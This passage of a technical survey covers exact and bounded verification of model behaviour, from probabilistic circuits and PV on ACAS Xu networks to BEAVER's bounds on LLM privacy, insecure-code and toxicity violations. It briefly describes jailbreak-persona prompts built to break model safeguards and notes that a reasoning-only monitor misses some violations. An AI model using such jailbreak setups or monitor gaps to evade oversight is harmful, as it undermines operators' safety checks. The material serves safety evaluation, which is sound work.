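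Higher moments can be computed similarly. If L and R are the scores from two independent halves, the average of (L + R)² is the average of L², plus twice the product of the two means, plus the average of R². The second moment of the triage score is 2.57 for severe patients and 8.77 for others, or 8.15 overall. Subtracting the squared mean, 2.59², leaves a variance of 1.44.

Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the k-th moment takes O(k²·s·t) time for circuits with s and t edges, provided the algorithm stores the answer for each pair of nodes. For the second moment and two circuits of 10,000 edges each, that is at most a few hundred million steps. The actual number is usually much lower because the algorithm only pairs nodes from the same place in the variable tree.

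If the two circuits follow different trees, the problem becomes #P-hard again. The proof takes a logical formula and gives each clause its own copy of every variable it uses. One small circuit groups the copies by variable and requires each variable's copies to agree. Another groups them by clause and checks that every clause is true. Each circuit is easy to handle alone, but averaging the second over the first gives the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. An operator who wants to combine a distribution with an existing model therefore can't choose the distribution's structure freely. In their experiments, Khosravi and colleagues fixed a random balanced tree first and trained both circuits to follow it.

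They used the moments to inspect a model of yearly health insurance costs. The average prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, but only $974 higher for women than for men. For the female smokers with one child mentioned earlier, the average was $30,974 in the southeast and $27,250 in the southwest. The standard deviations were $11,229 and $7,717, so its predictions for this group varied much more in the southeast.

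### What the sigmoid breaks

The algorithm requires the score to be a sum of parts. The sigmoid of a sum can't be divided into separate contributions, so computing the expected prediction of a logistic circuit is still NP-hard, even with a shared variable tree.

Their workaround is a Taylor series, which replaces the sigmoid σ near a chosen point α with a polynomial. The average of a polynomial needs only moments, and those are available exactly:

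$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]\approx\sum_{k=0}^{d}\frac{\sigma^{(k)}(\alpha)}{k!}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g-\alpha)^k\big]$$

Here g is the score, σ^(k) is the k-th derivative of the sigmoid, and α is usually the mean score. The first-order version is the sigmoid of the mean score, which is 0.070 for the triage model. Adding the variance term raises the estimate to 0.110, close to the true value of 0.115. Further terms make it worse, giving 0.126 at third order and 0.131 at fourth. The sigmoid's series around the mean score of −2.59 converges only for scores within about 4.07 of that mean, and the score of a patient with all three signs is 4.09 away. The moments are exact, but the final answer has no accuracy guarantee, so an operator should compare it with a sample before relying on it.

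The flag rate avoids this problem because the model flags a patient if and only if the score is at least zero. If a small logical circuit describes the flagged inputs and follows the distribution's variable tree, the flag rate can be computed exactly and quickly. Many models, though, have no such circuit.

### Predicting with missing data

Khosravi and colleagues tested expected predictions on four regression datasets with 36 to 182 yes/no features. They hid different percentages of the features and compared the exact expected prediction with several ways of filling in the missing values. These included means, medians, the most probable values under the circuit, and MICE, a widely used method that repeatedly predicts each missing feature from the others. The exact expected prediction had the lowest error overall.

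The running times were also competitive. The table gives the time in seconds for one run at a single percentage of missing features. "Sampling" means drawing completions from the same circuit and averaging the model's outputs.

| Dataset | Features | Learning the circuit (once) | Exact prediction | MICE | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 71 | 82 | 20 | 43 | 117 |
| Delta ailerons | 55 | 53 | 24 | 27 | 126 |
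| Insurance | 36 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 20 |
| Elevators | 182 | 2,105 | 31 | 364 | 994 |

An exact prediction took 12 to 60 milliseconds per record on a laptop, assuming each run covered the whole test set. That is fast enough for most live requests. MICE slowed down as more features were missing, and on the elevators data the team stopped using it when more than 30% were missing because it needed over ten hours.

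Khosravi and colleagues also tested classifiers on two sets of 28 × 28 images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion). The first-order approximation was more accurate than filling in missing values, although filling in the most probable values also did very well. Both methods use the learned distribution, which the researchers credit for the advantage. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit by fitting a good distribution and sampling from it, without replacing its classifier with a circuit.

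The experimenters chose which values to hide, so the results don't show how well the method works when nurses decide whom to test. The deployed model also had to be a regression or logistic circuit. Liang and Van den Broeck reported 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, better than some neural networks with ten times as many parameters, but handwritten digits are an easy test by current standards.

### Integrating over a model's logic

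Many deployed models are *piecewise linear*, meaning they follow a different linear formula in each region of the input space. Examples include ReLU networks, decision trees and random forests. *Weighted model integration* computes exact probabilities for such models. It describes the model and the property being checked with logical conditions and linear inequalities, then integrates a density over the region where they all hold. The density takes the place of the weights stored in a probabilistic circuit and can cover continuous measurements.

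For example, suppose the hospital measures oxygen deficit u and lactate v on scales from 0 to 1. The density is 4(1 − u)(1 − v), so most patients have low values. A network with one ReLU unit computes h = max(0, u + v − 1) and flags a patient when h is at least 0.5. The unit becomes a choice between two cases:

$$(u+v-1>0\;\land\;h=u+v-1)\;\lor\;(u+v-1\le 0\;\land\;h=0)$$

The solver adds the condition h ≥ 0.5, which fails when the unit is off because h is then 0. When the unit is on, the condition holds in the triangle where u + v ≥ 1.5. Integrating the density over that triangle gives 1/96, so the network flags about 1% of patients. To find the share flagged among patients whose oxygen deficit is at least 0.5, the solver divides 1/96 by the probability of that evidence, 1/4, and gets 1/24, or about 4%.

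The same solver can handle any property written in the same language. Morettin and colleagues cover fairness, robustness to noise, and agreement between two models of different types. They also check *monotonicity*, the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output, by comparing the outputs of two copies of the model on different inputs. If a property concerns only a classifier's decision, the final sigmoid causes no difficulty, because the solver can test the score before the sigmoid is applied.

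The first experiment used a network with two hidden layers of eight units to predict whether a person earns more than $35,000 from weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage. The data were synthetic, and a density estimation tree fitted to 10,000 records supplied the input distribution. The network reached 90% accuracy, but for one of the three inputs it violated monotonicity in about 20% of the input space. In another version of the data, women were paid less per hour. The network trained on that version became less fair to women as its accuracy improved, even though sex was not one of its inputs.

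Their larger network had three hidden layers of 32 units, but still only three inputs. For each of 100 test points, they checked whether moving the inputs by up to 0.2 would change the prediction with a probability above 0.1. The table gives mean times in seconds on a 28-core machine. "Splitting" means dividing the space into 16 parts and stopping as soon as the running total passes the threshold. Branch-and-bound verifiers develop this idea further.

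| Result | Test points | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction never changes | 72 | 100 | 102 |
| Changes with probability below 0.1 | 16 | 1,618 | 1,392 |
| Changes with probability above 0.1 | 12 | 5,067 | 2,744 |

The points with the most dangerous behaviour therefore took about 46 minutes each even with splitting, while a forest of 20 trees took just over two minutes for such points. Most of the speed in these experiments came from first finding which ReLU units could not switch on or off near the test point and replacing them with linear formulas. For a smaller shift of 0.1, this cut the network's average time from 276 seconds to 71, and the forest's from 230 seconds to 1.4.

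The solver has to find every region with its own linear formula and then integrate over each one, and both steps limit the size of the models. With three inputs, the 32 units of the first layer can divide the space into at most 5,489 regions. With twenty inputs, the maximum is about 4 billion. Integration also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, so Morettin and colleagues kept the number at three. An exact answer of this kind is realistic for a small model with a few numerical inputs that the operator can check overnight, but not for an image classifier.

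### Searching for discrimination patterns

A single fairness figure for two groups can miss unfair treatment of people who share several characteristics, or who leave part of a form blank. Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, look for *discrimination patterns*, cases in which someone's chance of a favourable decision changes sharply when they disclose a sensitive attribute. If x is the sensitive information, y is what the person has already disclosed and d is the favourable decision, the two form a pattern when

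$$|P(d\mid x,y)-P(d\mid y)|>\delta.$$

In the triage distribution, a patient with low oxygen is severe with probability 0.40, which rises to 0.64 if the patient also has a fever. If fever were a protected characteristic and severity were the decision, this would be a pattern for any δ below 0.24.

The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so Selvam and colleagues add one attribute at a time and stop extending a pattern when no further attributes could push the difference above δ. This requires the highest and lowest probability of d that any additional information could produce. These extremes always occur at complete inputs, because the probability for a partial input is an average over its completions. When the decision is at the top of the circuit, one branch describes people who get the favourable decision and the other describes everyone else.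 If the branches are deterministic and share a variable tree, an algorithm can find the extreme ratio of their probabilities in time that grows at most with the square of the circuit's size.

They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, with seven attributes. With δ = 0.1, their circuit had 1,164 patterns. Many were variations on the same problem, and one pattern, unmarried people with a low-to-medium supervision level, covered 512 of them. Another circuit, trained on data adjusted to remove bias, differed between groups by only 0.019 in its rate of favourable decisions, but it still had 659 patterns above 0.05, the worst with a difference of 0.225.

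Abandoning branches saved only a modest amount of time on the smaller datasets. Finding the worst pattern in COMPAS took 24 seconds, compared with 40 for checking everything. Random search found examples much faster. On Adult, an income dataset with 13 attributes, exact search found about 37,000 patterns above 0.05 in ten minutes, while random search found about 114,000, including one worse than any that exact search had found. But only a completed exact search can prove that there are no patterns.

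That certificate applies to the circuit, so it is most useful when the circuit makes the decisions. If the circuit only imitates a deployed neural network classifier, the network could still discriminate in ways the circuit doesn't reproduce.

### How far circuits have scaled

How often an operator has to settle for an imitation depends on how well circuits model complicated data. In *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained circuits with about 200 million parameters on ImageNet32, a collection of photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Their best circuit beat some well-known neural models, including Glow, a normalizing flow, but it needed 4.06 bits to encode each colour value, 0.34 more than a leading diffusion model. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 1,000 bits per image,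 and the diffusion model gives a typical photograph roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much probability as the circuit does.

Liu and colleagues identify training as a major obstacle, because the usual optimizers get stuck in poor solutions when circuits are large. To guide the circuit's training, they use a neural network to sort the training images into groups. Peharz wrote in 2026 that circuits and other tractable models often compete well with intractable ones or outperform them. He also suggests that many researchers neglect tractable models because they assume exact inference must reduce accuracy. He has worked on circuits for a decade, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his claim about performance is plausible for tables with a few dozen columns. For text, recent work attaches a small tractable model to a neural language model instead of trying to replace it.

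### Tractable surrogates of language models

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, a system that uses a *hidden Markov model* for this purpose. Such a model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces a token from its own fixed distribution. Zhang and colleagues fit the hidden Markov model to text sampled from the language model. They write the property as a *finite automaton*, which reads tokens one at a time, moves between a few states, and ends by accepting or rejecting the text. For example, an automaton can check whether a given phrase appears in a response.

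The algorithm works backwards from the last token. Suppose a hidden Markov model has a state A for text about accounts, which produces the word "password" 10% of the time, and a state B for other text, which never does. From A, it stays in A with probability 0.8. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.1. With one token left, the chance that "password" will appear is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 from A and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from B. With two tokens left, it is

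$$0.8\,(0.1+0.9\cdot 0.08)+0.2\cdot 0.01=0.140\ \text{from A},\qquad 0.1\,(0.1+0.9\cdot 0.08)+0.9\cdot 0.01=0.026\ \text{from B}.$$

Each extra token requires one more step like this. The total time is O(nmh²) for n tokens, an automaton with m edges, and a model with h hidden states. With 100 tokens, ten edges and 1,000 hidden states, this takes about a billion operations. Most of them don't depend on the text produced so far, so an operator can do them in advance.

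To steer the language model, Ctrl-G multiplies each possible next token's probability by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the finished text will meet the requirement. On a benchmark that asks for sentences containing given words, every sentence met the requirement. In human evaluations of text editing, a steered model with 7 billion parameters achieved over 30% higher satisfaction than GPT-4.

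An operator could use the same calculation to estimate how likely a language model is to produce a forbidden phrase. The main objection is that the answer is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the language model, with no limit on the error. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the approximation still holds for larger language models, and they take the quality of the steered text as evidence that it does. That quality doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because steering depends only on the relative sizes of the estimates for different next tokens. If the hidden Markov model made every estimate ten times too low, Ctrl-G would write the same text, but an operator relying on the estimates would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. The guarantee that the text meets the requirement doesn't show accuracy either, because it comes from an automaton that checks the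 actual tokens.

The operator could try to measure the error by sampling text from the language model and averaging the difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign to it. This average estimates the *KL divergence*. By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' answers to any question about the text differ by at most the square root of half this divergence. To guarantee an error below 0.05, the divergence must be below 0.005 for the entire response, or 0.00005 per token for a response of 100 tokens. A hidden Markov model is very unlikely to match a modern language model that closely. For small models, an operator can compute the disagreement exactly. Morettin and colleagues did this for a forest of eight trees and their larger network near each test point, although the hardest cases took over 50 minutes each.

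Surrogates also go out of date when the original model changes. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes a method that fits a hidden Markov model to a language model's initial weights, then uses it to steer the language model's reasoning during further training. An imperfect surrogate can still help produce useful training examples. But an operator who wanted risk figures for the trained model would have to fit the surrogate again after every update, and would still need to check its answers against samples from the deployed weights.

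## Guaranteed upper and lower bounds

A surrogate can give an exact answer that is wrong for the deployed model. Sound bounds come from the deployed model itself. An operator can stop the computation at any time and still have valid bounds. The usual technique is *branch and bound*, which splits a space into parts, settles the parts it can, and splits the rest again.

To bound a probability, the program sorts the parts into three groups. The property certainly holds in the good parts and certainly fails in the bad ones, and the program can't yet tell for the open ones. The three groups' probabilities add up to 1, so

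$$P_{\text{good}}\;\le\;P(\text{property holds})\;\le\;1-P_{\text{bad}}.$$

The gap between the two bounds is the probability of the open parts.

The small network with oxygen deficit u and lactate v shows how this works. It flags a patient when u + v is at least 1.5, and the exact flag rate under the density 4(1 − u)(1 − v) is 1/96, or 1.04%. The chance that u lies between a and b is (1 − a)² − (1 − b)², and the same formula applies to v, so the probability of any box is a product of two such numbers. Five splits produce six boxes:

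| u | v | Probability | u + v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.7500 | at most 1.5 | no flag |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1875 | at most 1.5 | no flag |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.0352 | at most 1.5 | no flag |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.0117 | 1.25 to 1.75 | open |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.0117 | 1.25 to 1.75 | open |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.0039 | at least 1.5 | flag |

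Each of the first three boxes touches the flagging region at a single corner, which has probability zero. The flag rate therefore lies between 0.39% and 2.73%. Cutting each open box into four narrows the bounds to 0.63% and 1.71%.

The open boxes always lie along the boundary between flagging and not flagging. With two inputs the boundary is a line, so halving their width roughly doubles the number of boxes needed to cover it. With five inputs the number can grow 16-fold, and with eight inputs 128-fold.

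### Boxes of inputs for a neural network

The range of u + v is obvious for any box, but a network with hundreds of hidden units needs a systematic method, called *bound propagation*. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds one layer at a time. The resulting range always contains the true one but is often too wide. Suppose one unit computes u + v, another computes u, and the output is the first minus the second. The output equals v, which lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the shared u and gives a range of −1 to 2. A more careful method called CROWN bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs, so the two copies of u cancel.

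Boetius and colleagues combined bound propagation with branch and bound in an algorithm called PV, short for Probabilistic Verification. The operator first writes the property as a score g that is zero or more exactly when the property holds. For the small network, g is u + v − 1.5. PV then works as follows:

1. Start with a single box that contains every possible input, and with bounds of 0 and 1.
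2. Pick the open boxes with the highest probability, in batches so that the processor can work on many at once.
3. Use bound propagation to find a range for g on each box.
4. If the lowest value of g is at least zero, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If the highest value is below zero, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
5. Split the boxes that remain open and return to step 2.

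PV handles the most probable boxes first because settling one moves the bounds furthest. It splits a box by halving the range of a continuous input, and does the same for a whole-number input but rounds the cut point. For a categorical input, it separates one category from all the others. If an input has no upper limit, PV cuts at larger and larger values until the remaining tail has too little probability to matter.

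PV also has to choose which input to split. It can split the one with the widest range or quickly estimate which split would tighten the bounds most. The estimate worked best in experiments, but the proof that the two bounds eventually meet requires PV to split the widest range at least occasionally. This reportedly slows PV only a little.

PV requires the exact probability of any box, which can be computed when the inputs are independent or follow a Bayesian network or a mixture of simple distributions. Boxes are much easier to integrate over than the regions in weighted model integration. Correlated Gaussian inputs don't meet the requirement directly, but the operator can add a linear layer to the front of the network that turns independent Gaussians into correlated ones.

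A query that combines several probabilities needs bounds on each. Suppose the hospital knows only that the flag rate is between 3.0% and 3.5% at its first site and between 5.3% and 6.0% at its second. The ratio must then lie between 0.50 and 0.66, so the model fails the 0.8 test for demographic parity. PV refines all the probabilities in parallel and stops as soon as the combined range is narrow enough to answer the query. PV could run forever if the true ratio were exactly 0.8.

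### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft, consists of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. One standard safety property requires that, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five possible advisories. Boetius and colleagues computed bounds on how often three of the networks violate this property. They compared the bounds with the exact rates from ProVe_SLR, a tool that Marzari and two co-authors published in 2023.

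| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV's bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV's bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV's bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The times probably understate PV's advantage, because Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, while the exact tool's developers timed their tool on more powerful hardware.

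How long an operator has to wait depends on the required limit on the violation rate. For network 4,3, ten seconds are enough to prove that the rate is below 3%, and an hour is enough to prove that it is below 2%. A limit of 1.5% is still undecided after an hour because the true rate is so close to it.

Methods that accept a small risk of error can be faster. A sampling-based tool called ε-ProVe took 20 seconds to find an upper bound of 0.73% for network 4,9, with 99.9% confidence. PV's guaranteed upper bound was still 1.55% after a minute. For the other two networks, PV had the tighter bound within ten seconds, while ε-ProVe needed about a minute. In a larger set of tests, PV produced a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

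All these percentages assume a uniform distribution over the encounters the property covers. They are therefore shares of the input space, and the rate in real flights could be much higher or lower. PV can handle more realistic distributions, so this limitation comes from the benchmark.

The other ACAS Xu experiment, with the mean running time of 21 seconds, allowed only two of the five inputs to vary. Half of those problems took six seconds or less, and the slowest took 209 seconds. A deployed model with most of its inputs observed is a similar case, because PV only needs to split the missing inputs.

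### How the number of inputs limits the method

Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to find where PV stops working. In it, a model uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first of the eight versions has sex as its only input, and each later version adds another, such as age, education or weekly working hours. The task is to decide whether a neural network with ten hidden units satisfies demographic parity between the sexes when the input distribution is a Bayesian network fitted to the data.

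All the inputs are discrete, so a program could enumerate every combination of their values. There are two combinations in the first version, 38,000 in the fourth and 2.4 billion in the eighth. Enumeration was faster than PV for up to three inputs, and PV was faster after that. PV solved every version with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but it exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

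Using larger networks on the four-input version hardly changed the running time, even with single layers of up to 10,000 units or stacks of up to ten layers. The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one and may have had equally simple decision boundaries. A network that had to be large to predict well would probably have a more complicated boundary and therefore more open boxes.

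PV therefore suits a credit or triage model with a handful of uncertain inputs, which an operator can check overnight or after each retraining. The thousands of uncertain pixel values in an image classifier are far too many for PV, unless the operator restricts the question to a few ways the image can vary.

### A tree of responses for a language model

With a language model, the operator can fix the prompt and study the randomness in the response. The space to split is then the set of possible responses, arranged as a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. One *forward pass* (one run of the model on the text so far) gives the probabilities of all the branches leaving a node.

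Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, grows this tree one node at a time. Suppose someone asks a hospital chatbot for another patient's phone number, and the property is that the response doesn't reveal it. For simplicity, suppose some first tokens are complete responses. After one forward pass, complete responses that satisfy the property have probability 0.55, and complete responses that violate it have probability 0.05. Two unfinished beginnings remain, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10. BEAVER expands the more likely one next, and its 0.30 splits into 0.20 for responses that satisfy the property, 0.06 for responses that violate it and 0.04 for responses that are still unfinished.

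| Step | Safe | Violating | Open | Bounds on a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Expand the root | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 + 0.10 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Expand the 0.30 branch | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.04 | 0.75 to 0.89 |

If the hospital requires a safe response at least 90% of the time, it can stop here, because the upper bound of 0.89 shows that this prompt fails. If it requires only 80%, it has to continue.

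A modern language model's vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens, so keeping every branch would be impractical. BEAVER keeps no more than the 500 most likely tokens at each node and 10,000 open nodes overall. It discards the rest but leaves their probability in the upper bound, as if they all led to safe responses. This makes the bounds slightly wider, but they are still valid.

BEAVER can also save forward passes when later text can't undo a violation. In one example, a model suggests shell commands, and any response containing the delete command "rm" is a violation, so BEAVER can stop exploring a branch as soon as "rm" appears. Checking only complete responses takes eight forward passes and gives bounds of 0.58 to 0.91. Checking early takes five passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

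### Why the likeliest beginning comes first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method can finish with fewer expansions than one that always expands the likeliest open node. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, and the search finishes when no open node has a probability above ε. Any method must therefore expand every unfinished beginning with a probability above ε. Adding tokens to a text never raises its probability, so every shorter beginning that leads to one of these also has a probability above ε. A search that always takes the likeliest node will therefore expand all of them before any less likely one. In the phone-number example with a tolerance of 0.05, every method has to expand the root, the 0.30 branch and the 0.10 branch, but none needs to expand the 0.04 branch.

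The theorem doesn't guarantee the narrowest bounds for a given number of passes. The 0.30 branch might have split into a thousand unfinished pieces, leaving the gap unchanged, while the 0.10 branch might have ended at the next token. We can't know this before running the model, although we can guess.

An alternative search rule that favours parts of the tree where violations have already been found certified more prompts. For the smallest model on the secure-code task, it certified 73 prompts as safe instead of 54, and 105 as risky instead of 103. But it used 30% more forward passes.

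### What BEAVER found in five models

The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, and three tasks:

- *Privacy.* The model sees five names with email addresses and then a sixth name. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email collection.
- *Secure code.* The model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before an insecure line. A response fails if it matches a rule in an automatic detector of insecure code.
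- *Toxicity.* The model continues a sentence chosen to provoke offensive text. A response fails if a classifier called Detoxify gives any part of it, from the beginning up to some token, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

Each task had 300 prompts, which combined these requests with system prompts designed to break down the model's safeguards. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the model gave a safe response less than 90% of the time. The table adds up their results for all five models, for a total of 1,500 verdicts per task.

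| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Secure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

A model's ranking depended heavily on the task. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity (54 out of 300), but it had 103 for secure code, close to Gemma-3-12B's 117.

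The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random responses. It adds each new response's exact probability to the lower bound or subtracts it from the upper bound, so its bounds are also guaranteed, and chance affects only which responses it finds. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity with 4.4 times fewer forward passes, and 1.2 times as many for secure code with 1.5 times fewer. On the privacy task the verdicts were almost the same, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

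This way of using samples is demanding and makes sampling look worse than it is. The limit of 2,500 passes per prompt allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of a model's responses to some prompt are toxic, about 39 of those 78 will be toxic, which leaves no practical doubt that the rate is above 10%. The sampling verifier still can't certify the prompt if those 39 responses have tiny individual probabilities. BEAVER's advantage therefore matters much less to an operator who would accept 99.9% confidence than to one who needs certainty.

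Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on the secure-code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds on the privacy task. The program handled 32 prompts at once, so a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model. On the toxicity task, the property test, Detoxify, took 73% of the time, so speeding it up would help more than speeding up the language model.

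### The cost of narrower bounds

Almost half of the secure-code verdicts were undecided, and the obvious remedy is a smaller tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on the 300 secure-code prompts:

| Tolerance | Average gap between bounds | Undecided prompts | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 176 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 143 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 99 | 6,126 |

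Each step takes more than five times as many passes and removes less than 40% of the gap. If this pattern continued, reducing the average gap to 0.01 would take tens of millions of passes per prompt.

A "safe" verdict therefore still allows up to 10% of responses to be violations, which would be alarming in a product with a million users. To prove that fewer than one response in 1,000 is a violation, BEAVER would have to settle more than 99.9% of the probability. That may be possible for a short answer in a fixed format, but not for open-ended text. Operators usually have to estimate the rate of rare violations from samples.

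Proving that a rare violation is possible takes much less work. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. They search the same kind of tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. To guide the search, they compare the model's internal activations on examples of harmful and harmless responses, and favour tokens that push the activations in the harmful direction. This heuristic is unproven, but if it works badly, the bound is low but still valid, because the sum can't exceed the true probability wherever they search.

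Random sampling is poor at establishing a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' examples, sampling at a moderate setting produced no harmful responses to a prompt, so the lower confidence limit was zero. A search that finds a single harmful response gives a positive lower bound, even if that response has a probability of one in a billion.

A one-sided bound can never show that a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also argue that the method finds fewer risky prompts. They wrote their own version of it and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task for two models. On secure code, it certified 12 and 13 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxicity, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. A competing team ran this comparison, and the 10% threshold they used favours a method that checks likely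 responses first. The comparison doesn't show which method is better at finding a violation with a probability of one in a million.

### From single prompts to a distribution of prompts

Operators usually care about more prompts than BEAVER can verify, so it verifies only a sample. If BEAVER certifies 103 of 300 prompts drawn at random from a distribution as risky, that count is like the number of heads in 300 tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula for such counts, then gives 95% confidence limits of 29% and 40% on the share of the whole distribution that BEAVER would certify as risky.

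Here are the lower limits for all five models:

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 33% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 34% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45% | 46% | 90% |

The 42% that the paper's introduction gives for every task holds only for privacy. The lowest limits are 27% for secure code and 14% for toxicity.

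Undecided prompts count as not risky, so only the lower limit applies to the true share of risky prompts. On secure code, Qwen3-4B had 103 risky prompts and 143 undecided ones, so between 34% and 82% of the sample could be risky. An operator can get a valid upper limit by counting the prompts that BEAVER certified as safe. There were 54 of these, which shows with 95% confidence that at least 14% of the distribution is safe and therefore that at most 86% is risky.

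Wadhwa and colleagues built their prompts by randomly inserting instructions, such as an order not to redact the email address, into a small number of jailbreak personas. Their certificates therefore cover only that style of attack. An operator can run the same calculation on prompts drawn from recent traffic to get a certificate for ordinary use.

Sampling can also cover a part of the response that is too long to enumerate, such as the chain of reasoning that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and used BEAVER to bound only the answer that follows each chain. On the secure-code task, some chains contained draft code that passed the security test. The final answer was still certified as risky after 22% of these chains for one reasoning model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed because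 it stopped before the insecure line. A monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss these violations.

### What the guarantee depends on

Length is the main restriction. The number of beginnings with a probability above the tolerance grows with the length of the response and with the variety of things the model might write. A limit of 32 tokens covers a line of code or a short sentence. BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so a harmful passage that starts at token 33 doesn't count.

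The property test matters just as much, because if Detoxify misses an insult, BEAVER counts the response as safe. In an earlier version of the toxicity experiment, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 243 to 201 out of 318. Both counts were correct for their own definition of toxicity, so the operator has to decide which definition matches the harm.

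The main results are also for a model that samples tokens from its raw probabilities, a setting known as temperature 1. Many services use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, and exclude improbable tokens. Bounds at temperature 1 don't apply to such a service, but BEAVER can compute bounds for the modified probabilities, which is easier because fewer responses are plausible. With a temperature of 0.7 and only the most likely tokens allowed, the number of undecided secure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the number of forward passes fell by almost three-quarters.

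Computer arithmetic adds a small uncertainty to guarantees of this kind. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that PV doesn't account for rounding errors. Wadhwa and colleagues found that repeating a run changed 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. An operator should therefore leave a small margin between the bound and the threshold.

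### Using the bounds on deployed weights

BEAVER does the same computation before or after deployment, although Wadhwa and colleagues describe it as a pre-deployment verifier. Anyone with the deployed weights can run it offline on prompts from the service's logs, using the live service's system prompt and temperature. A company that uses a model through an interface that hides the token probabilities can't do this and would have to ask the provider.

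After an incident, the operator can take the prompt that caused it and bound the probability that the model's response contains a violation. If the lower bound is 20%, other users who send the same prompt will often get a violation too, so the operator should act immediately. If the upper bound is 1%, violations are rare for this prompt, although they could still be more common for similar prompts.

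An operator can also include an output filter in the property. BEAVER accepts any fixed test of the response, so the test can count a response as a violation only if it is harmful and the filter would let it through. The resulting bounds describe what users would see. To bound what someone could extract from a downloaded copy of the model, the operator would leave the filter out.

Two minutes is too long to spend checking a prompt while a user waits. But some services send the same few prompts thousands of times a day, for example to sort incoming messages into categories. The operator can verify those prompts in advance and store the verdicts for use in live requests.

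## Estimates from samples, including rare failures

For open-ended text, sound bounds are usually too wide to show that a violation is rare. An operator who accepts a stated level of confidence instead of certainty can estimate the violation rate from random samples. Sampling works for any model the operator can run, with any number of inputs and any length of output.

### Counting failures

Monte Carlo estimation means drawing n inputs independently from p, running the deployed model on each, and reporting the share that have the property. If the true probability is P, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and P) is

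$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}.$$

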